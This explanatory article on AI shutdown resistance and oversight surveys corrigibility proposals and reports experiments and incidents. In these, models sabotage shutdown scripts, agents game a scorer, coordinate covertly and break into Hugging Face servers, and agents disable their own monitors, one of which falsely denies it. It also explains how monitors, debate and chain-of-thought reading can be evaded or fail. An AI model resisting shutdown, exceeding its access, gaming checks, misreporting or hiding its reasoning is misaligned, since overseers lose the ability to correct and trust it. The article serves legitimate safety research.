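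Hudson tried a version of the method on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the original goal and 1% with the transformed one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in 92% of cases. The experiment tested whether the models would follow a description of the goal, and Hudson expects training with the goal to have a more robust effect.

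### Systems that want to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) suggests giving an AI the main goal of being shut down, and having it help people if it can't achieve that goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes a similar system as a tripwire, because an AI that learned how to escape human control would use this ability to switch itself off.

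An AI whose main goal is to be shut down might threaten or manipulate people into doing it, as Soares and colleagues had pointed out. Conitzer proposes making shutdown easy for any system capable enough to be dangerous. The AI runs inside two sandboxes, which are software barriers that restrict what it can do. The inner one is deliberately weak and has a shutdown button just outside it, while the outer one is as strong as possible. For example, if unrestricted internet access would be dangerous, the designers can set up a web page that shuts the system down when anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. An AI that gained access to the internet could then shut itself down immediately.

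Conitzer gives an informal proof that people using this design would never create a dangerous system, but it needs four assumptions:

- Every dangerous ability comes only after a weaker version that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system with the weaker ability before building one with the dangerous ability.
- The tested system does escape and press the button at once.
- Its developers then stop building stronger systems.

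The second assumption looks hard to meet after the sudden jump in OpenAI's results on the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range. One model could be too weak to escape and the next could be dangerous, with no test in between. The fourth assumption depends on how people respond to a shutdown, and they might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

The AI might also fail to pursue its stated goal. For example, if earlier training has taught it to complete every objective, it might delay its shutdown to finish the secondary task. Conitzer also considers an AI that works out how to switch itself off only after people have depended on it for years. For these reasons, Conitzer presents the design as an addition to other safety methods.

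### Writing deference into principles

Developers can also tell a model to accept correction and train it to do so with written principles and examples, as Anthropic does with its constitution. They can explain that training is imperfect, that the model may have flaws it can't detect, and that people need to be able to fix them. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that in some sense understood that it might be flawed. In 2015 nobody was close to expressing this idea in mathematics, but a language model can at least learn it from ordinary writing.

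This method needs no special reward function and reduces performance only slightly, but it isn't guaranteed to work. Thornley's concerns about a trained dislike of interference apply here too. The model might learn several specific rules rather than the general idea, so that it doesn't block a shutdown button but still misleads the person who decides whether to press it. The dislike may also be strong enough for every situation in training but too weak when the model has an exceptional chance to achieve its goals.

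The results of the experiments on training text are further reasons for caution. A few contrary examples overrode a written charter, and fuller explanations strengthened bad habits as well as good ones.

One response to the problem of weak principles is to give deference absolute priority, so that no amount of success at anything else can outweigh it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities with this kind of priority, along with incomplete preferences, in a game where a robot can block or cause its own shutdown. But almost any action has some tiny chance of interfering with people's control, so an agent that put avoiding this above everything else might do nothing at all.

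### Is the problem overstated?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad argued that researchers have not shown that shutdown is difficult in the cases that matter most. To support fears of an existential catastrophe, they need to show that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise cause one. An agent that sometimes ignores an instruction to stop solving mathematics problems is much weaker evidence. Thorstad thinks the experiments published so far are too limited to show that shutdown is hard in catastrophic cases.

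Thorstad replies to Thornley's theorem with the example of his dog, which likes to pick up disgusting things in its mouth. The dog would rather eat them, but it drops them when Thorstad tells it to, so its preferences depend on whether he has asked. Thornley's model describes what an agent prefers before anybody has made a request. A request gives the agent evidence that carrying on may be harmful. It also matters to an agent that cares about people's wishes, which will see a difference between interfering with a shutdown button before people have asked it to stop and doing so afterward.

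The evidence in a request can be strong. Suppose that an agent thinks carrying on has a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of a catastrophe worth −500. The average is 4.9, so it prefers to carry on. Suppose also that people ask it to stop in 90% of the cases that would end in catastrophe and in 5% of the others. After a request, the probability of catastrophe is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

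The average value of carrying on is now about −68, so the agent prefers to shut down.

But the −500 is the agent's own valuation. An agent that cared only about paperclips would learn just as much from the request and might use the information to hide. Thorstad accepts that an agent with no concern for people would behave differently, but argues that those who fear this must show that training is likely to produce such an agent. An agent could fail to do everything people want and still heed an urgent warning about a catastrophe. He makes a similar point about Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one.

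Thornley can reply that POST is a third line of defence, meant for systems in which attempts to instil good values and an aversion to resisting have already failed. Even if a system with decent values would accept shutdown, POST could still be needed. But the less likely the first two defences are to fail, the less performance developers should give up for a third.

Thorstad argues that POST greatly reduces an agent's performance. In the grid experiments, pressing a button lets an agent play for longer. If an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one, a POST agent that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always plays the long game and collects 100. The designers' measure of usefulness still gives the POST agent a perfect score, because it compares the agent only with the best result for the length it chose.

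The loss would often be smaller outside the grid. The agent in this example can decide exactly how long it will run, but a real agent usually faces some chance of shutdown at every moment, whatever it does. Under Thornley's conditions, it would pursue its goal normally and make no effort to change those chances. It would still be less useful where people want it to keep itself running. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, for example, a POST robot has no reason to spend time recharging. Designers could treat a flat battery as a pause instead, but they would have to make many such decisions correctly.

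The criticism also applies less to the other designs. Hudson's transformation does not reduce performance before an update request, at least in theory. Conitzer expects that an AI seeking its own shutdown would waste some effort trying to escape, but would soon do better to give up and work on its task. Thorstad's charge of a high safety tax is therefore a good argument against POST in some situations, but not against corrigibility in general.

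### Deferring to people or acting on good values

A system that always defers to people will carry out their mistakes. One that acts on its own values will avoid some of those mistakes if its values are good, but may do great harm if they are bad. Developers have to choose between these two designs before they can tell whether a system's values are good.

Suppose a system with good values would do 1 unit of extra good by acting on its own judgement instead of deferring, and one with bad values would do 100 units of extra harm. Deferring is then better on average unless the chance that the system's values are good is above 100/101, or about 99%. If bad values would do only 2 units of harm, the threshold is about 67%. So the case for deference is strongest for powerful systems that are poorly understood, and it should weaken as people find better ways to check a system's values.

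This calculation assumes that a system with bad values would still defer. Whether it would depends on why it defers. In the off-switch game, and in Thorstad's account of an agent that respects people's wishes, deference follows from good values, so it probably disappears if the values are bad. POST and the corrigibility transformation are meant to make deference independent of the system's other goals. Suppose a system's values have a 10% chance of being bad. If its deference depends on those values, the chance that both fail is also about 10%. If its deference instead has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1%.

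A corrigible system could refuse to help with something it considers seriously wrong, while still letting people switch it off or retrain it. This would prevent some of the harm that comes from pure obedience, and people could still correct the system if its judgment of what is wrong was mistaken. But they could also retrain it to stop refusing, so this protection depends on who controls the training.

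## Whether present systems resist shutdown and correction

The leading AI systems of 2026 are not guaranteed to accept shutdown. Training has made them somewhat inclined to stop when told to, and researchers measure this inclination by interrupting agents mid-task. Several incidents during the year also showed what agents can do when nobody interrupts them in time.

### Thirteen models and a shutdown warning

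The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The model could allow the shutdown or interfere with the script and carry on. As Thorstad explains, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions.

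When the models had no instructions about shutdown, eight of the thirteen interfered with shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials, according to ScienceAlert. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown. Grok 4's methods included disabling the shutdown script or replacing it with one that did nothing, and it then checked that the sabotage had worked.

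Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to allow the shutdown. This cut the rate of resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction made clear that it applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task. It fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. The researchers also moved the basic instruction to the system prompt, the part of the input where developers put standing orders, which should carry more authority than a user's message. This made most of the models more likely to resist, and Grok 4's rate rose to 97%.

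Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Schlatter and colleagues considered survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as explanations, but thought these couldn't fully explain the refusals. They suspect that reinforcement learning teaches some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions carefully.

### Survival or an unfinished task

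A system might resist shutdown out of self-preservation, because it values its own continued operation, or out of task persistence, simply because stopping would leave its current job undone. A Palisade spokesperson gave ScienceAlert the example of a robot that looks both ways before crossing the road to fetch coffee, because being hit by a car would prevent it from delivering the coffee. Omohundro's chess robot reasons the same way, but a system that persists only with its current task has no reason to avoid shutdown once it has finished.

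A Google DeepMind team tried to separate the two explanations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. The team used an earlier version of Palisade's set-up, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and applied stricter scoring. It counted anything except immediately asking for the next task as a failure, even if the model only looked around before complying. Gemini complied 7% of the time without instructions about shutdown, and 84% when the user had told it in advance to comply.

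Whenever Gemini failed despite this advance instruction, its written reasoning was that it needed to finish the task, or at least avoid losing its unsubmitted answers. The team therefore rewrote the instruction to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, and that Gemini should comply by continuing to request the next task. The team also tried two other changes that should matter to a system that wants to survive.

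| Change to the experiment | A strong survival drive predicts | Task persistence predicts | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions put shutdown first and explain how to comply | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | More resistance | Compliance | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model submits its answers | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |

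The team ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini and 500 times each with o3 and o4-mini, and all three models complied every time. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

This is good evidence that these three models had no survival drive strong enough to override a clear order. A weaker drive could still exist, as the team acknowledges. The models may also not have treated the threat as real. Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply under the original instructions, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures after an advance instruction. The team did not test Grok 4, which had shown the most resistance. When the team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own set-up, they worked less well than its own wording, so fairly small differences in an instruction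 can change the result.

A commenter on the post argued that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. According to the commenter, the models had inferred that avoiding shutdown would help with their task, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and they stopped avoiding it only because they currently give higher priority to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that a model that adopts a goal from its prompt is a powerful and dangerous tool, but less worrying than one with its own goal that persists across tasks. If developers can set the goal in each session, they can also add limits that override it.

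The reader answered that a model wouldn't need a lasting goal, because it could rediscover the value of survival in every session. This is right in principle, but such a model can also receive a clear order in every session. The harder problem is that somebody must think of the order beforehand. The reader predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have stopped the sabotage. The reply agreed, because the user's intent is unclear to the model in such an odd situation.

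### ShutdownMod

Palisade's experiment used only one kind of task, and a model could not tell whether the shutdown message came from somebody in charge. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both weaknesses. The team includes Elliott Thornley, who proposed the POST agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs.

ShutdownMod takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it off partway and inserts a request to stop. The model being tested can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the operator sent it. If the model instead issues another command for its task, the software blocks it and records a failure.

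Biyani and colleagues tested whether seven models would stop when asked. They used 50 tasks from each of two standard tests of coding agents, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions of real developers working with an agent. They interrupted each task or session at ten points with six kinds of request, including a bare order to stop and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions.

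They also ran the two standard tests without the signature check. In another experiment, they hid fake orders to stop in files and data that the agent read as it worked. The right response was to carry on.

| Model | Failed to stop: developers' sessions, with check | Failed to stop: Terminal-Bench, with check | Failed to stop: Terminal-Bench, no check | Fake orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
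| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, some apparent resistance may therefore be sensible caution. Fable 5 ignored 23% of genuine but unsigned requests to stop, and all but one of the fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped, so anyone who could insert a line of text into a file could interrupt its work. The check greatly reduced this conflict between obeying genuine requests and ignoring fake ones. Part of the improvement may have come from the accompanying instructions, which named the trusted operator and listed stopping as an available action. Clearer instructions had also helped in Google DeepMind's tests.

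Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure, since 61% of the failures in the developers' sessions came after the model had asked for a check and learned that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 confirmed one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. Another time, it took a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% early in a task to 6.1% near the end. Task persistence could explain this, because an agent near the end has more finished work to lose, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

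In most failures on the two standard tests, the agent issued its next command rather than refusing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed these failures.

The results cover a much wider range of work than the mathematics problems, and the developers' sessions are harder to recognise as tests. But ShutdownMod doesn't repeat the most alarming part of Palisade's experiment, because the model has no shutdown script to sabotage. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request would get a perfect score. The models also pursue only the goals in their prompts, so the results don't show how a model would behave if it had acquired a bad goal in training.

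The experiments on Grok 4 and Grok 4.6 are too different to compare directly, so Grok 4.6's much lower rates may not reflect an improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's simulation measures how often the model oversteps, not whether it stops when told to. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, by contrast, Astra overstepped more often than Sol.

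### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody told them to stop during the attack, so they had no shutdown order to refuse. The incident is still relevant to shutdown because the agents kept going long after their work had stopped serving its purpose, and because OpenAI took so long to notice.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Stuck agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead, and about 700 of them eventually joined the attack.

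In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' reasoning on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer or its code, 89 in finding solutions, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the figures come from an automated analysis that the investigators did not have time to check in detail. The attack could not have helped the agents, because they had already worked out how to produce answers that OpenAI's version of the scorer would accept. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but this version didn't.

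Some agents ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to gather information for the rest. This is weak evidence against a strong drive to survive, because many of them thought they had already lost their chance to pass and so had little left to give up. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated until others persuaded it. The behaviour is better evidence that the agents had adopted a shared goal that no person had given them.

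The agents combined previously unknown flaws to gain control of machines at Hugging Face, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few declined to take part. None alerted a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so.

Training may have made this behavior more likely. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools didn't work, and sometimes earned rewards for it. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure on these tasks.

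OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. In early July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage, and engineers rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the agents' messages. The tests restarted on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to communicate. Engineers had closed some of the security holes, but the agents still had the same habits and impossible tasks.

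The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know until a week later. OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not using them on these tests. When a security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, OpenAI began to stop the runs, and it reports no attempt by the agents to prevent this. People could still stop these systems once they knew they needed to. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and restarted one large training run only on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

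About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest were an unreleased research model. In ShutdownMod's trials with a signature check, Sol failed to stop at most 0.3% of the time. A model can therefore reliably stop on request and still do great damage before anyone asks it to.

### Agents that weakened their monitors

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases from October that concern correction more directly. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair at OpenAI switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched a chat history as a reason to silence the alerts. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a program's monitor to make the program match the code the agent was copying. The agent then told its user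 that it hadn't removed the monitor.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

A coding agent that already had access to the software needed little skill to do these things, but the motive is less clear. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says this may have been "benign" over-persistence, but it has no satisfying explanation and hasn't ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring. The false denial is especially hard to explain as excessive obedience. It could have been an attempt to hide the change, or the kind of false report that coding agents sometimes give about unfinished work.

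Researchers could test for deliberate evasion by giving agents many similar jobs in which the component that gets in the way is sometimes a safety monitor and sometimes something harmless, such as a visitor counter. An agent that removes obstacles only to finish the job should remove both about equally often. If it removes monitors more often, or lies more often about having removed them, the case for deliberate evasion is much stronger.

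In July, OpenAI described a case with a clearer motive. A model on a long-running task took a series of steps that got it past a scanner, and it told the user that this was their purpose. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but people would not have approved the result. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions. The model's openness suggests that it treated the scanner as an obstacle to finishing its task.

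Anthropic and Meta have also reported agents escaping from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake identities online and to put malicious code into a public software project. These incidents show initiative and a disregard for limits, but they don't show whether a model would accept correction afterwards.

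Outsiders can't calculate how common such behaviour is from the cases that companies publish, because a company may leave out many minor cases and can't describe those it never noticed. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI changed its approach to disclosure this year because misalignment had begun to cause "new types of real-world impact".

### What a small act of resistance shows

Thorstad thinks such experiments provide little evidence about an existential catastrophe, and he points out that the models harmed nobody by continuing with the mathematics problems. The study covered only one task, most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from Grok 4, and further clarification removed the effect in the models that Google DeepMind tested. ShutdownMod partly addresses the single-task limitation, but its low failure rates mostly support Thorstad's caution.

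The strength of the motive also matters. Suppose an agent assigns a value *g* to finishing its task and a weight *c* to the drawbacks of resisting shutdown, including the effort involved and any reluctance to disobey or do harm. It resists when *g* is greater than *c*. In the original mathematics experiment, *c* was close to zero, because resisting took only a few commands and no instruction forbade it. Even a slight preference for finishing could then produce resistance in 90% of runs, so the high rate doesn't show that the preference was strong.

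Clearer instructions raise *c*. One sentence stopped nearly all the resistance in o3 and GPT-5, which suggests that *g* was small compared with their tendency to obey. Grok 4 needed a much stronger instruction. A takeover would require an agent to act despite a far higher *c*, since it would have to seriously harm people and disobey many clear orders. The agent would probably also need a goal that outlasted the task. In the blackmail experiment, Claude did harm a fictional person, but it had few other options.

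All this is reassuring about today's motives, but less so about whether people can correct a system. An operator who needs an agent to stop gains nothing from learning that it carried on out of diligence. Even a low failure rate matters when many copies are running. If 700 agents received an order to stop, and each independently had a 0.3% chance of ignoring it, about two would carry on, on average. The chance that at least one would do so is

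1 − 0.997^700 ≈ 88%

Operators can also end the agents' processes from outside, without the agents' cooperation. But this works only if people know which agents to stop and still control the machines those agents run on. Even if it doesn't value its own survival, a persistent agent can make itself harder to identify by removing a monitor that gets in its way, and can weaken operators' control by taking over other computers to finish its task.

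Persistence could also become a bigger problem as developers train models on longer tasks and reward them for overcoming obstacles. OpenAI now says it is training its models to recognise broken or impossible tasks and ask for help or stop safely. This addresses a cause of the July attack, but the reward has to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. If the reward for stopping is too generous, agents may learn to give up early, and developers who want useful products will be tempted to reward persistence again.

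## Overseeing systems that are hard to check

An agent that stops when told to is safe only if someone tells it to stop in time. The people overseeing it have to notice that something is wrong, judge the problem correctly, and act while they still can. The argument that an AI could gain total control depends on the assumption that they will fail to do this once the AI passes some level of capability.

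Overseers don't have to catch every mistake to defeat that argument. Most failures leave people able to repair the damage, so the failures that matter are those that would take this ability away. A takeover would probably also require many steps, each with some risk of discovery. If each of 50 steps had an independent 5% chance of giving the system away, the chance that nobody would notice any of them is

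0.95^50 ≈ 8%

The chances of spotting each step may not be independent, though. If nobody is watching the machines the system works on, as in OpenAI's July tests, 50 steps are no easier to spot than one.

### Why each step gets harder

No person could read everything that thousands of agents write, so developers use other AI systems as monitors. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor that detects a mistake, an unauthorised action or an unapproved strategy can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally. It calls for independent evaluators to work inside the companies and check that monitors cover every internal use, would detect a rogue agent and are trustworthy. Trust is a problem because developers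 often build monitors from their own internal models, and a monitor based on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots.

Monitors also raise false alarms, which people have to separate from the real ones. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour, and a monitor flags 95% of those sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million sessions it flags 95 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. At ten minutes per alert, the checking would take about 1,700 hours. Checking takes longer, and may be impossible, if the agent is better at the work than the reviewer. Someone who doesn't fully understand a chip design can't easily tell whether a strange change to it is an error, sabotage or a clever improvement.

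The faster an agent works, the harder it is to intervene in time. An agent that acts once a second can take 600 more actions during a ten-minute review. The monitor could suspend the agent during the review, but then each of the 10,000 false alarms would delay a harmless job, and a company in a hurry might not accept that.

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined five sources of evidence about what an AI system is doing: its behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal network activity, how it stores memories, and training that teaches it to be honest. They interviewed 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes effectively. By December, test results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) showed that many of the properties overseers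 rely on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Debate

Research on scalable oversight mostly tries to improve judgement. People can often check work that they couldn't do themselves, as when someone who can't solve a sudoku confirms that a finished one is correct. Debate is meant to help when even checking is too hard for the judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and it works like this:

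1. Two copies of a model give different answers to a question.
2. They take turns making short statements that defend their own answer or attack the other one.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both copies learn to argue better.

For example, suppose one copy gives a false total for a million payment records, and the other copy challenges it. The first copy must then give a subtotal for each half of the records. If the subtotals add up to the false total, at least one of them is false, and the honest copy challenges that one. After 20 rounds of halving, the disagreement is about a single record, so the judge can expose the error by reading only that record.

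Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, debate greatly extends what a judge with limited time can check. A judge with one adviser can verify answers to problems in the class NP, where each solution comes with a short proof. Two perfect debaters would let the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes finding the best move in many two-player games. In their small experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% when two competing debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

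The method assumes that the debaters really compete, that the judge decides the final small disagreement correctly, and that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. The last assumption can fail. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be able to tell that the conclusion is wrong, but if it challenges a step at random, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent uses. Their proof covers only arguments in which small errors in judging individual steps don't greatly change the conclusion.

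Debate has had some success in experiments with language models. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%. But the debaters' advantage came from having read the story, not from being much cleverer than the people judging them. A far more capable debater might make a false answer sound convincing.

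### Training a strong model on a weak one's answers

Another approach accepts that the judge will make mistakes and hopes that the stronger model won't copy them. The model may already understand a task from pretraining, in which case imperfect examples only have to show it what people want. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with small models standing in for human judges:

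1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to some questions.
2. The supervisor answered new questions and got some of them wrong.
3. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's answers.
4. They compared the student with an identical model trained on correct answers.

The result is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (model trained on correct answers − supervisor)

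If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the model trained on correct answers 80%, the share recovered is 60%.

Burns and colleagues used a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 to train GPT-4, and recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap on standard language tasks. They got this result by changing the training to encourage the student to be confident in its own answers, even where the supervisor disagreed. Simple training recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This is discouraging because developers use such predictions to train assistants.

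The method works best when the supervisor's mistakes look like random noise. But suppose the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, always by accepting false claims that sound expert. A student that learns to predict the supervisor's opinion agrees with every training example, while a student that gives the true answer agrees with only 90% of them. Training then favours predicting the supervisor's opinion, for the same reason that a flawed grader favours reward-seeking. And if a model knew more than every human expert, nobody would have the correct answers needed to measure the share recovered, so developers would have to trust the method where they had never tested it.

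### How success falls as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues tried to measure how far a weaker overseer can fall behind before oversight fails. They treated oversight as a game between the overseer and the system, and gave each player an Elo rating, like those in chess. If the system's rating in the game is *g* points higher, the overseer's chance of winning is

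1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

This is 24% for a gap of 200 points, 9% for 400 and 1% for 800. A model's rating in a particular game doesn't rise at the same rate as its general ability, so the researchers measured the relationship in four games.

They also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The table shows how often this oversight succeeded when the final system was 400 points stronger in general ability than the original overseer.

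| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding players who hide their role) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code (finding a flaw planted in a program) | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates are even lower for stronger systems. Debate did much better than the other games, but its success rate is far too low to safeguard against catastrophe.

Adding more overseers doesn't always help. With a gap of 400 points and no other advantage, a single overseer succeeds 9% of the time. If a middle model splits the gap into two steps of 200, each step succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed only 6% of the time. A chain can help when each overseer has some advantage, such as more time or access to records. If that advantage is worth 400 points at each step, the chance of success is 50% with one step, 58% with two, 56% with three and 31% with ten. Each extra step makes each gap smaller but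 adds another chance to fail.

These games are simplified, and each is a single contest. In practice, overseers might have several chances to catch a system, or might have to catch many copies of it. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to a real takeover, but they are good evidence against assuming that a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger system, can be extended without limit.

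### Reading a model's written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads this reasoning may find a bad plan before the model carries it out. In a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught 95% of cases of two kinds of cheating, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60%. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview for sabotage, it compared the model's reasoning with what the model told people. It found the messages misleading significantly more often than those of Claude Opus 4.6, a difference that the final messages alone could not have shown.

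A model's reasoning isn't a complete record of how it reaches an answer. In another 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints that changed their answers, then checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on newer research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

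Reading a model's reasoning works best on tasks that the model can't do without writing out its working, and there are fewer of these than there used to be. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of what models can do without written working. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute gave models mathematics problems and rated them by how long a student at a high competition level would need. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40 minutes.

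OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives two reasons to expect the decline to continue. Models that predict text better, and those with some newer designs, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way. In the institute's tests, recent models also left certain things out of their reasoning more reliably than older ones when instructed to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without instructions.

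The institute still considers monitoring models' reasoning useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of thought. When OpenAI's agents tried to weaken the monitoring around them, they still described this openly in their reasoning. An attempt to take over the world would presumably take far more thought than cheating on a test, so evidence of it should remain in the reasoning for longer. But the institute has seen no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

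### Why rewarding clean reasoning destroys evidence

If a model writes "I'll fake this result", an obvious response is to penalise it for writing that. The model can then improve its score either by no longer faking results or by faking them without writing about it.

Suppose honest work on a hard task earns an average reward of 0.5, because it often fails, and a shortcut earns 1. The developers subtract 0.6 whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut. The shortcut fails slightly more often when the model can't plan it in writing, so taking it without mentioning it earns an average of 0.95.

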